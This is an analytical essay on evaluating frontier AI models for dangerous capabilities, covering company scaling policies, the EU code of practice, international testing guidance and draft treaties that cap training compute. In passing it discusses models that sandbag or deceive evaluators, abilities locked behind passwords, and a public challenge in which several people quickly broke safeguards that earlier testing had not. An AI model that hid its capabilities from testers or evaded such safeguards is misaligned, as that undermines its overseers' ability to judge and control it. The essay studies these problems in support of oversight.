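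Another part of the 2023 policy was easier to check. A model counted as ASL-3 if it already had the dangerous ability or could gain it through further post-training that cost less than 1% of its total training cost. This rule set how much elicitation testers had to allow for, which many threshold definitions leave open. For a model that cost $500 million to train, the limit would be $5 million. Refusals could not keep a model below the threshold, because removing them would almost certainly cost less than that.

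Anthropic also planned what to do if it learned that it had under-elicited a model already on the market. It would stop supplying the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. It expected the buffer to make a full withdrawal unnecessary in most cases.

### Forecasts in place of a number

In October 2024, Anthropic dropped both the sixfold buffer and the 1% rule. It explained that specific methods can become outdated as research advances, and that the science of evaluation was "not currently mature enough to make confident predictions about the precise buffer". The problem was that Anthropic could not justify a particular number. It still wanted its models to stay well below the thresholds, and it gave its testers more general duties:

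- They had to show that they could not get sufficiently useful results from the model, using enough resources to judge what realistic attackers could achieve. They tested versions without safety training and, at minimum, fine-tuned them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often.
- They had to forecast informally how far more training and elicitation would improve the results before the next full round of tests.
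- They had to run a full round after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation. The old three-month interval had forced teams to put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones.

The elicitation duty mainly addressed the outsider gap. Anthropic asked whether a model would stay below a threshold, barring surprising advances in "widely accessible" techniques, which a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information. This standard excludes the private methods of Anthropic's own engineers, which may matter most for a trigger based on AI research. The forecasts came closer to covering the developer gap, but Anthropic called them informal and described the underlying problem as an open research question.

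The 2024 policy also required Anthropic's staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough below the threshold. If they could not, the company would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold". Under this rule-out standard, a measured score below the threshold is not enough on its own to avoid the precautions. Anthropic warned that there might be a long period in which nobody could either show that a model was close to a threshold or rule it out.

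### Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Astra

In May 2025, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for them. These safeguards include filters against dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic (2026) later described the general difficulty with its models' capabilities as "substantial uncertainty about whether they have definitively passed those thresholds".

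Anthropic gives biology as its example. Its models passed most of the tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but those tests could not show that the risk was high. It supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

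OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. It treated the product as "High" in biology as a precaution. In August, after the fine-tuning experiments, it judged gpt-oss-120b to be below High. OpenAI had evidence for that distinction, but a doubtful result would also have had different consequences for the two systems. OpenAI could keep its safeguards around ChatGPT agent, but users could remove them from gpt-oss, so treating gpt-oss as High would probably have prevented its release.

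In August 2026 OpenAI said it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, in cybersecurity. In September it found that the model had. Waiting for proof would have delayed the precautions by a few weeks, which could matter a great deal for a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in important systems. But one confirmed case doesn't show how often a "cannot rule out" decision is a false alarm.

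Such doubt can also last a long time. In February 2026, nine months after the Opus 4 decision, Anthropic still described the evidence on biology as ambiguous. If Anthropic had halted training as a precaution, its newer models would not have overtaken the laboratory study, and the result might have been more useful. But the halt would have had to last until the study was finished, with no guarantee of a clear answer.

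### What version 3.0 kept and dropped

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect in February and removed most of the specific testing duties.

| | 2023 | 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | Sixfold in effective compute | No fixed size, informal forecasts | No fixed size or forecasting duty |
| Timing | Tests every fourfold increase in effective compute and every 3 months | Full tests after a fourfold increase or 6 months of enhancements | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months |
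| Elicitation | Best known techniques, allowing for work worth up to 1% of training cost | Enough to judge what realistic attackers could achieve | No specific duty |
| If safeguards are not ready | Pause training | Use interim measures, and pause training of equally or more capable models if security is inadequate | Delay only in certain competitive situations |

The Risk Reports must still include evidence about capabilities, and Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk. It continues to say that a developer should make a strong argument for safety, but now as a recommendation for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It promises to delay development until it has such an argument only if it has a significant lead with a highly capable model. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it promises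 to match them, and to delay if it cannot.

Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies will set the pace. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi counters that the policy change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points seem fair. Anthropic's argument is a reason to doubt any single company's promise to stop, but it is much weaker against an agreement that binds all the leading developers. In version 3.0, Anthropic itself recommends that third parties decide whether developers' safety arguments are adequate, and that countries harmonise their standards of evidence.

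### Early-warning thresholds and the industry's guidance

Google DeepMind uses early-warning thresholds, which a model should reach before it has the capability of concern. Anthropic's 2024 policy used the same approach for AI research. The company was concerned about models that could fully automate a junior researcher's work or dramatically accelerate AI progress. It would first check whether a model could independently do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert 2 to 8 hours. If the model could not, Anthropic would consider the more serious capability ruled out.

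Testing for a lower warning threshold takes far fewer resources than testing for the full capability, and the distance between the two levels acts as a margin. But a warning threshold stops being useful once models pass it. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, so a test at 2 to 8 hours can probably no longer rule out anything for a leading model. Evaluators then have to test for the dangerous capability directly or find another warning sign between the two levels. The elicitation gap also affects early warnings, because poor testing can make a model miss the lower threshold too.

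*Frontier Capability Assessments*, published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, collects the practices of the leading developers that belong to it. The Forum advises developers to match their elicitation effort to what relevant adversaries could realistically achieve, to keep test versions of their models that rarely refuse, and to work closely with post-training teams. It also advises them to allow for better techniques, treat results as valid for a limited time, or both, because outsiders often improve their methods soon after a release.

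The Forum does not specify how large this margin should be, how long a result stays valid, or how to decide when a capability is serious enough to require more safeguards. A developer could follow all the advice and still choose a margin too small to make a difference.

It also warns that an attacker could combine a model that produces good ideas with another that is better at carrying them out. The combination could be above a threshold even when each model is below it. This would be particularly hard to account for in a capability finding, since tests usually examine one model at a time. An inspector could give the tested model access to other models as tools, but the result would then change whenever a better companion model became available.

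### What could carry over to an agreement

The 1% rule is the easiest part to adapt, because it defines "enough elicitation" as a budget that inspectors can check. The parties would have to agree on how to calculate training cost, and would probably need to set a minimum budget so that models that were cheap to train were not tested superficially. Retesting after either a set amount of growth or a set time would also be transferable, and so would the 2023 plan for a model that turns out to be under-elicited.

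Effective compute itself is less suitable. The 2024 policy bases it on a weighted set of tests in areas such as coding and science, so the result can depend on the weights if, for example, a model has improved fourfold in coding but only twofold in biology. An inspector would also need the developer's records of earlier models to establish a baseline, and rival governments could dispute the choice of tests, weights and baseline.

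The freedom to choose tests causes a deeper problem because governments are unlikely to accept tests that a rival's developer picked for itself. Anthropic abandoned tests fixed in advance because its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve each one, and governments would need even longer to approve new tests. Under version 3.4 of the policy, from July 2026, Anthropic still leaves the final decision on each Risk Report to its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of its own staff. In some cases, its board and an oversight trust must also approve the report.

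Companies can also change what a threshold requires of them. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month the company applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4. This version narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would not significantly affect the risk. That may be right, but a treaty party could not expect to narrow its duties so close to the time they applied. Not every revision loosened the rules. According to Anthropic's update log, version 3.2 in April 2026 gave the oversight trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports.

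GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes these policies as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the precautionary decisions are weaker evidence for how a training trigger would work, because they mostly required extra safeguards instead of a halt. Anthropic says it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards at reasonable cost. It expected the measures at higher levels to be far harder, and perhaps impossible without help from others, so it rewrote the policy before reaching those levels.

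Anthropic had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found that its own uncertainty made "a weak external case for taking multilateral action". If a company's admission that it cannot rule out a danger does not persuade others to add safeguards, it is unlikely to persuade a government to stop its leading developer from training, unless that government has already agreed that such doubt is enough reason to do so.

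## The EU code of practice and the international evaluators' guidance

Companies can rewrite their own safety policies, as Anthropic did, but the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets a public EU standard for many of the same decisions. The chapter covers the small number of models that could cause what EU law calls systemic risks. Signatories have to assess at least four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

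Independent experts drafted the code, and signing it is voluntary. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding, although this is not conclusive proof. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, developers that do not sign the code must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

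### A safety margin without a number

Signatories define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. When they decide whether the model's risks are acceptable, they must include a safety margin that takes account of several uncertainties:

- The tests may have under-elicited the model, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past (the testing gap).
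- The model may become more capable after the assessment (the developer gap).
- Someone may get around the safeguards or switch them off.

The code names under-elicitation as a reason for a margin, but it requires only that the margin be "appropriate" and gives no figure or method for calculating one. Suppose two developers both set a tier at 50 solved tasks, and each has a model that solves 42. Both could claim to have followed the code even if one added 5 points for under-elicitation and treated its model as below the tier, while the other added 10 and treated its model as above it.

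The reference to past accuracy suggests a way to set the margin. If better techniques had later raised a developer's last five results by an average of 9 points (an invented figure), a 5-point margin would be hard to defend. Finding the real average would require retesting old models with new techniques, which developers have little commercial reason to do.

Signatories to the code may proceed with development, sale or use only if they find the risks acceptable, so an unfavourable assessment could in principle stop training as well as a release. But developers make the assessment themselves, and the code's listed responses are to restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards and assess it again, none of which explicitly requires them to halt training.

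### How much elicitation is enough

Signatories to the EU code of practice must use "at least state-of-the-art" elicitation that minimises the risk of under-elicitation and of deception by the model, including sandbagging. The code's examples are more computation during the test, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and better prompts. It defines best practice as what developers accept as working best, and the state of the art as going beyond that. A developer therefore can't defend a weak test by saying that its competitors test the same way.

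Unlike Anthropic's old limit of 1% of training cost, this standard rises whenever someone finds a better technique. It is also harder to check than a budget, because an inspector and the developer may disagree about what the state of the art is.

The standard sets two minimum requirements. Testers must match the scaffolds and tools that people are likely to use with the model, including set-ups the developer is only considering. They must also match the elicitation abilities of the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario. The developer writes those scenarios, so it largely decides whether testers have to match a lone amateur or a well-funded criminal group.

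The code's rules on protecting model weights do specify a budget for one type of attacker, an outside group without state backing. The group has the skill of about ten experienced security professionals, several months and up to €1 million. Elicitation requirements would be demanding if developers had to match this profile. AISI paid about $10 on average for a hacking run of up to 50 million tokens, so a tenth of that budget would buy roughly 10,000 runs.

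For loss of control, testers still have to meet the code's general standard and match the expected use, but there is no obvious misuse actor whose skill sets the minimum. A training trigger for AI research would have the same problem, since the people most likely to use the capability are the developer's own engineers.

Timing is a more serious gap for a training trigger. Signatories must complete the full assessment before they release a model, but during training they may use "lighter-touch" tests at points they choose. Those tests don't have to meet the elicitation standard, so an unfinished model could look far weaker than it would after post-training, as METR's raw GPT-4 did.

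The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the practices of eight developers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba, with the elicitation standard. Outsiders can thus use the standard to judge companies that never agreed to it, to the extent that those companies publish their practices.

### Time, staff and access

The code specifies the resources needed for good elicitation. It gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most evaluations, about the same as the month METR planned for. The team needs people with relevant expertise, and the code suggests that a doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of work in the field would qualify. The team also needs enough computation for long runs and repeats, and engineers who can fix bugs and refusals that "might lead to artificially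 lowered capability estimates".

Testers must have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activity, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers must also bring in qualified outside evaluators who do not depend on them financially, and give those evaluators adequate time, information and access.

The requirement to use outside evaluators has two exceptions. A developer that looks early enough and finds nobody qualified may go ahead without them, but must take the added uncertainty into account. A developer also doesn't need them for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. This means that the new model scores no more than negligibly higher than the old one on a set of quick benchmarks, and that the developer knows of no other reason to expect materially more risk.

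Under the second exception, a developer that under-elicited a new model's capabilities could get a score no higher than the old model's, and then skip the outside evaluation that might have revealed the mistake. The code requires a "sufficiently wide safety margin" here too, but again lets the developer decide how wide.

After release, signatories must give some independent evaluators free access to the most capable version and to the one with the fewest safeguards, unless the same exception applies. Signatories normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This puts evaluators in a stronger position than METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI could block conclusions that relied on non-public information.

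### What developers must document

By the time it releases a model, a signatory normally has to send a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must include:

- how the developer elicited the model, ran each test and scored it
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- the access and resources that the internal and outside testers had
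- the safety margin, and the conditions under which the case for release would no longer hold
- the techniques the developer intends to use to improve the model over the next six months.

Five samples are too few for checking elicitation. If a spurious failure spoiled one run in ten, five random samples would include no spoiled runs 59% of the time (0.9^5). About 30 samples would give a 95% chance of including at least one. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and should probably do so whenever a score is close to a tier.

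The plans for the next six months help an inspector estimate the developer gap, because they show which improvements are coming. Signatories must also update the report if further post-training, new tools or more inference compute materially changes what the model can do, or if testing methods improve enough to cast doubt on the old result. For their most capable models, they normally send an update every six months.

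Signatories must keep the underlying documents for at least ten years, so the AI Office could check an old result against what people later learned about the model. The public gets only a summary, and only where one is needed to assess or reduce the risks. Even the AI Office's copy may be redacted if national security laws that apply to the developer require it. That exception would be a serious problem under an international agreement, because a government could use its own law to redact the most important evidence.

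### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the EU AI Act has allowed the European Commission to test models itself or appoint independent experts to do so, so it no longer has to rely on these reports. It can use this power to judge compliance when a developer's information is not enough, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel.

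Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can demand a model's weights, its source code, the systems that host it and every level of access that the developer's employees have. The developer must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also require the developer to switch off any logging that would record the tests, which makes it harder for the developer to learn the questions and train a later model on them.

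When the Commission appoints experts, it must consider their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides. This partly answers the criticism that evaluators depend on the goodwill of the companies they test.

Refusing access may itself lead to a fine, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a guide by the law firm Wilson Sonsini. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* gives the maximum as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a serious risk and initial evidence of an infringement.

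The regulation also contains a partial solution to the secrecy problem in METR's investigation of Anthropic. A developer facing a fine can appoint outside lawyers and technical experts, who can normally read the Commission's documents unredacted but may not share the contents, even with the developer. Governments could use a similar arrangement to contest a capability finding without giving a rival's secrets to their own companies.

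These powers still fall short of what a training trigger needs. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. Read literally, this could leave the Commission unable to test an unreleased model that a company was using to speed up its own research. The emergency measures also depend on an apparent breach of the Act, and reaching a capability level is not in itself a breach. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* also notes that models released before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027.

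### The international network's steps for elicitation

The EU code requires good elicitation but doesn't explain how to do it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives more practical advice to third-party evaluators who run existing tests with automatic scoring. The network is a group of government bodies from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and changed its name in December 2025.

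The guide treats elicitation as an experiment in which evaluators change one part of a test, see what happens and try again. To keep this from inflating the final score, they divide the test questions into three separate sets:

1. They use an exploratory set of about two to five questions to see how the model behaves and find obvious problems.
2. They use a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the questions, to improve the prompts and settings. They record each change, the reason for it and its effect.
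3. They run the finished set-up on an evaluation set, typically the remaining 20–30%, and report only that result. They must not look at these questions earlier.

METR's guidelines separate practice tasks from test tasks for the same reason. But when questions are scarce, this separation makes the final score less precise. A score near 50% on 100 tasks has a 95% margin of error of about 10 points. If an inspector keeps only 25 of those tasks for the final run, the margin grows to about 20 points, and a model that scored 40% could easily have a true score above a 50% trigger. The network presents its percentages as a rule of thumb, and the number of questions kept for the final run matters more than their share of the total. For a training trigger, it would be better to tune on a separate set of similar tasks and keep the whole official test for the end.

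Under the strict reporting rules, evaluators record the model version, the company hosting it, the version of the test code, the prompts, the reasoning effort and whether safeguards were on. They keep full logs of what the model and any automatic grader did, list the settings they tried and rejected, and give a margin of error. They should also report any sign that the model recognised the test. A second inspector could use this record to repeat the test or look for elicitation that the first one missed.

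Much of this comes from NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmark tests from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The network took its design principles from the draft and refers readers to it throughout for details. The draft uses "performance optimisation" for what the network calls capability elicitation. The network added more specific advice for third-party evaluators and based the division into three sets on AISI's protocol.

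The guide would be of limited use for a capability finding as it stands. It does not cover how to interpret results, so it does not help evaluators decide whether a score is close enough to a threshold to count. It also leaves out tests of agents, which matter most for hacking and AI research, and refers readers to METR's protocol and other work. Finally, it lets evaluators measure a model's typical performance rather than its best, which would be too low a standard for a training trigger.

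The network suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores to check that the set-up works. This is a sensible way to catch a faulty installation, but it would be risky between rivals. A developer that wanted a low finding could publish low scores, and an inspector who matched them might stop looking for better elicitation.

### What published studies leave out

Academic researchers often fail to report even the basic settings. *Frontier Lag* started with 112,303 records of papers from January 2022 to April 2026 and identified 18,574 that evaluated language models, in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the papers available in full stated when the researchers ran the test. Among those on models that can reason at length before answering, only 21.2% disclosed whether that feature was on. In abstracts, the figure was 2.2%. AISI's researchers found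 that token budgets often go unreported too.

The audit also measured how far the tested models lagged behind the best one publicly available at the time. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and it was growing by about 4 points a year. Most papers gave no test date, so the audit estimated one. For the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. The estimated dates may have inflated the main figure, or researchers who report dates may also choose better models.

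This gap differs from the elicitation gap because it compares two models rather than two ways of testing the same one. The audit also did not rerun any tests to see whether the conclusions would change. Its figures on missing settings are more relevant here. They suggest that an authorised body could not base a finding on published academic results, because in most cases it could not tell how hard the researchers had tried to draw out the model's capabilities.

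Small omissions can also add up. The audit illustrates this simply with nine separate settings, each of which brings out 95% of what it could. If the effects multiply, the whole test brings out only 63% (0.95^9), or 39% if each setting brings out 90%. Real settings interact and can make up for one another, so these figures are not estimates of any actual gap, but they show why an inspector shouldn't dismiss a setting just because its own effect is small.

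### Joint tests by national institutes

The network has run three joint exercises to see whether institutes in different countries could test models in the same way. The main lesson of the pilot, in November 2024, was that small differences in method can have a large effect. Singapore AISI, that country's AI safety institute, and NIST both published the report. The differences it lists include:

- the exact version of the model and of the benchmark
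- quantisation, which means storing the weights with less precise numbers to save memory
- the hosting service or hardware
- temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are
- limits on the length of answers
- prompts, agent design and the method of scoring.

An inspector could easily miss some of these, because two services can offer a model under the same name while one runs a compressed, weaker version.

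Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led an exercise in February 2025 that tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. The exercise tested safeguards, so it is less relevant to capability findings.

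The same countries and the EU tested AI agents in July 2025. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the cybersecurity work. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the hacking tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

OwnYourAI, a commercial vendor, has published a summary that appears to describe these hacking tests and identifies the two models only as E and F. According to the summary, the choice of benchmark made the biggest difference. A higher temperature reduced Model E's success rate but did not affect Model F's. Changing the prompt or removing individual tools had no significant effect, and Model E often used up a larger token budget and still didn't solve the harder tasks. This is second-hand evidence about two models, so it can't show which settings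 matter in general. But if it is right, inspectors who agreed on a common temperature could still favour one developer's model over another's.

### What this means for rival inspectors

These institutes were trying to agree, whereas inspectors from rival states would be less willing to share their methods and quicker to suspect each other, so they should expect honest results to differ. Suppose the trigger is 50 solved tasks out of 100. One government tests a compressed version of a model through a hosting service and reports 46, while another tests the full weights and reports 53. Each might accuse the other of cheating, although both reported what they saw.

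Agreeing on every setting in advance would prevent that dispute, but it could lock in poor elicitation, because a prompt that suits one model may be bad for another. The network's guide suggests a better approach, in which evaluators always score answers the same way but may adapt the prompts and settings to each model if they want to know what it is capable of. Rival inspectors could therefore agree on the tasks and the scoring, and let each team elicit the model's capabilities as well as the team can.

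It would then make sense to give the most weight to the higher valid score, since successes are stronger evidence than failures. But the higher of two scores is more likely to have benefited from luck. If both teams are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 5 points, the higher one will overstate the model's ability by nearly 3 points on average. The inspectors can correct for this by running the higher-scoring set-up again on new tasks.

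To do that, the parties have to share the set-up. They may be willing to show each other their prompts and scaffolds, but full logs also contain the test questions, which a government might pass to its own developers. A joint team could hold the logs and the unused tasks, or the parties could release the logs only after retiring the questions.

A larger obstacle is limited participation. Neither China, home to DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, nor India is a member of the network. Chinese evaluators can use the public guide, but they had no say in it and may be reluctant to accept a method based on an American draft. The United States is a member but does not appear among the participants in the two 2025 exercises. The network has therefore shown how friendly institutes can find the causes of their disagreements, but it has not yet tested its methods between governments that might want different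 answers.

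## Draft treaties on halting AI training

Inspectors from rival states would have less to argue about if an agreement limited something easier to measure than capability. Most proposals use training compute, the number of operations that go into training a model, because inspectors can find and count the chips that perform them. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Some proposals use the threshold to decide which models need a capability finding, while others use it in place of a finding.

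### A compute threshold that leads to an audit

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. National safety institutes would set a compute threshold and audit every model above it during development, with access to its inner workings. If the institutes determined that a model posed an unacceptable risk from misuse, malfunction or loss of control, governments would have to ensure that its development paused.

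The provisions set two different standards. The institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, but the duty to pause applies only if they determine that it does. Suppose an institute measures 35 solved tasks against a danger level of 50 but suspects that its own elicitation was poor. It has neither become convinced that the model is safe nor determined that it is dangerous, so training can continue even though the first standard suggests that it should wait.

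The treaty's provisions don't mention under-elicitation, but the review that precedes them notes that changing a prompt can significantly alter a result and that some developers claim to elicit more from their models than outsiders can. It also reports the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe, while one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. Barnett and Thiergart take nearly the opposite view of failures, and Righetti's view is reasonable only if the testers elicited the model's capabilities well. The deepest form of access that Scholefield and colleagues describe would let auditors fine-tune a model, but the treaty doesn't require them to.

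Institutes may also have such deep access only in their own country. Other governments would then have to accept the home institute's results and would find it hard to tell a thorough test from a superficial one.

### A compute cap in place of a capability finding

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. All four authors work at MIRI, including Barnett, who also co-wrote Barnett and Thiergart. They would prefer to limit capability directly, but "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" before training what a model will be able to do, so they limit compute instead. They describe their figures as best guesses.

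| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed techniques |
| Above 10^24 operations | Prohibited |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10^23 operations | Prohibited |

The agreement would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen of these chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A developer could therefore reach the lowest threshold on unmonitored chips, but reaching the cap would be impractical.

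A limit on training compute avoids most capability findings. An inspector who wants to know whether a run exceeded 10^24 operations doesn't need good prompts, a large token budget or a password that unlocks hidden abilities. Sandbagging doesn't matter either, because it doesn't change how much compute was used to train the model.

One clause does depend on capability. It lets the coalition's technical body pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The agreement doesn't define "worrisome" or say how to test for it. The voting rules weaken the clause further, because either government can veto an order to pause a run that is under way. Before a run starts, by contrast, either country's inspectors can block it by withholding approval. One country's doubts are therefore enough to stop a run before there is a model to test,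 but may not be enough to pause it later.

### Existing models and better scaffolds

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. The agreement lets people keep using them, partly because many of their weights are already public, and limits only further training.

That limit still leaves room for a lot of elicitation. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 5 × 10^24 operations to train. Fine-tuning at 1% of that, the upper end of what Davidson and colleagues found typical, would take 5 × 10^22 operations, half the permitted amount. Fine-tuning at about 0.1%, as with Toolformer, would take 5 × 10^21 and wouldn't need approval. The limit also applies to each run separately, and the definitions leave unclear whether operations from several runs on the same model are counted together.

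Scaffolds are harder still to control. The agreement's definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes prompting and anything else that doesn't change a model's parameters. Scher and colleagues write in their commentary that restrictions on research should cover better algorithms for inference, but the article itself lists only training methods and chips. Someone who wrote a much better scaffold for a 2025 model might therefore break no rule. The gain might be modest, as it was in METR's GPT-4 experiment. But AISI's hacking tests showed how much a larger token budget can add, and the agreement allows people to run existing models on monitored chips.

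Scher and colleagues mention that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better on a critical test, and they want the technical body to watch for such discoveries. But the relevant article lets the body require tests only of models that developers create through declared training under the agreement. A company with an unreleased model from before the agreement could refuse testing, as long as it didn't train the model further. Extending the article to existing models would be a simple fix.

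Even then, a bad result would leave the technical body with few options, since lowering a training cap doesn't affect a model that already exists. Scher and colleagues accept that dangerous existing models would require more invasive controls on their use. They left these controls out because in August 2025 existing models didn't "obviously seem capable enough" to contribute substantially to superintelligence. That judgment is an informal capability finding, and METR's later investigation of Anthropic suggests it is out of date. Governments that signed such an agreement today would first need a proper finding on existing models.

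### What a fixed cap allows after a few years

A compute cap also becomes looser over time if nobody changes it. Suppose a capability is dangerous at the level that developers could reach with 10^25 operations and the methods available when the agreement took effect. The cap of 10^24 then starts with a tenfold margin. If better methods make each operation g times as effective every year, a model trained at the cap reaches the danger level after t years, where

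10^24 × g^t = 10^25, so t = 1 / log10(g).

Anthropic informally estimated that post-training enhancements alone gave a threefold gain each year. Scher and colleagues cite a separate estimate that better algorithms cut the training compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. If the two gains are independent, the combined gain is ninefold each year. The agreement's restrictions on research are meant to slow these gains, so the first row of the table assumes a much lower figure.

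| Yearly gain from better methods (g) | Years until a model at the cap is dangerous | Cap after two years that would preserve the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.7 | 4.4 × 10^23 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 1.1 × 10^23 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 1.2 × 10^22 |

Nobody breaks the rules in any of these cases, and the training records show the same 10^24 operations at every inspection. If training efficiency tripled every year, a model that needed 10^24 operations at the start would need only 10^22 after about four years. A developer could then train it in a week on 16 unmonitored chips.

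Real progress would be less smooth. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. The yearly figures also come from periods of open research, and compute-equivalent gains vary widely between tasks. The table therefore shows how sensitive the cap is to progress, not how long it would last.

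The technical body would test models trained below the threshold and lower it if the models had become too capable. These tests would be open to the same elicitation gap. Testers who used an old scaffold or a small token budget would underestimate how far methods had advanced and leave the threshold too high. The head of the technical body can lower a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change needs the approval of both the United States and China to last beyond 30 days, so either government could let it lapse if it doubted the tests.

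### Models that were never dangerous

A compute cap also stops models that would have done no harm. For example, the agreement would have prohibited training gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI judged to be below its High level.

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement gives up beneficial capabilities, but they argue that nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and that a cap set too high could do far more damage than one set too low. To limit the loss, the agreement would let people keep using existing models and would keep research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, legal. The technical body could also exempt safe activities, including self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 operations. But someone would have to judge that a large model is safe before exempting it, and a model trained for medicine might have other abilities that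 nobody tested.

The reply is convincing for a decision made before training, when there is nothing to test. It is weaker once training has begun, because audits like those in the Conditional AI Safety Treaty could let a harmless model continue. Whether such audits are better than a crude cap depends on how well the auditors can elicit the model's abilities. If they often miss 20 points out of 100, the cap may be safer than a precise threshold that they can't measure against. But stopping every large model is hard to justify if they rarely miss more than 2.

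### When to relax the limits

Underestimates of AI capability also matter when governments consider loosening a cap. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) assumes a compute limit like MIRI's and examines the "relaxation conditions" that should be met before it is loosened, expecting the limit to rise in gradual steps. None of the arms control and environmental treaties surveyed in the paper sets conditions for ending the whole treaty because it has achieved its purpose, so negotiators have little precedent to follow.

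Finke doesn't discuss under-elicitation, which could undermine several of the paper's conditions. Suppose the parties agreed to raise the cap tenfold if the best model trained under it still solved fewer than 50 of 100 network intrusion tasks. The inspector whose model solved 35 tasks with a small token budget and 55 with a larger one would recommend raising the cap after the first test but not after the second. This mistake would let every developer train larger models, whereas an ordinary finding of "not reached" clears only one model. Raising the cap gradually would limit the damage only if inspectors retested the older models with current techniques before each increase.

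Another possible condition for raising the limit is that a model exceeds a set level of capability but produces no harmful output when testers attack it. If testers failed to bring out the model's abilities, the limit would stay in place too long, but if they failed to get past its safeguards, the limit would rise too soon. Finke gives an example of the second error. In about 3,000 hours of testing, no tester got a protected system to give harmful answers to all ten test questions, but when the developers opened a challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. This example concerns safeguards rather than capability, but it shows how quickly a larger group of testers can overturn a reassuring result.

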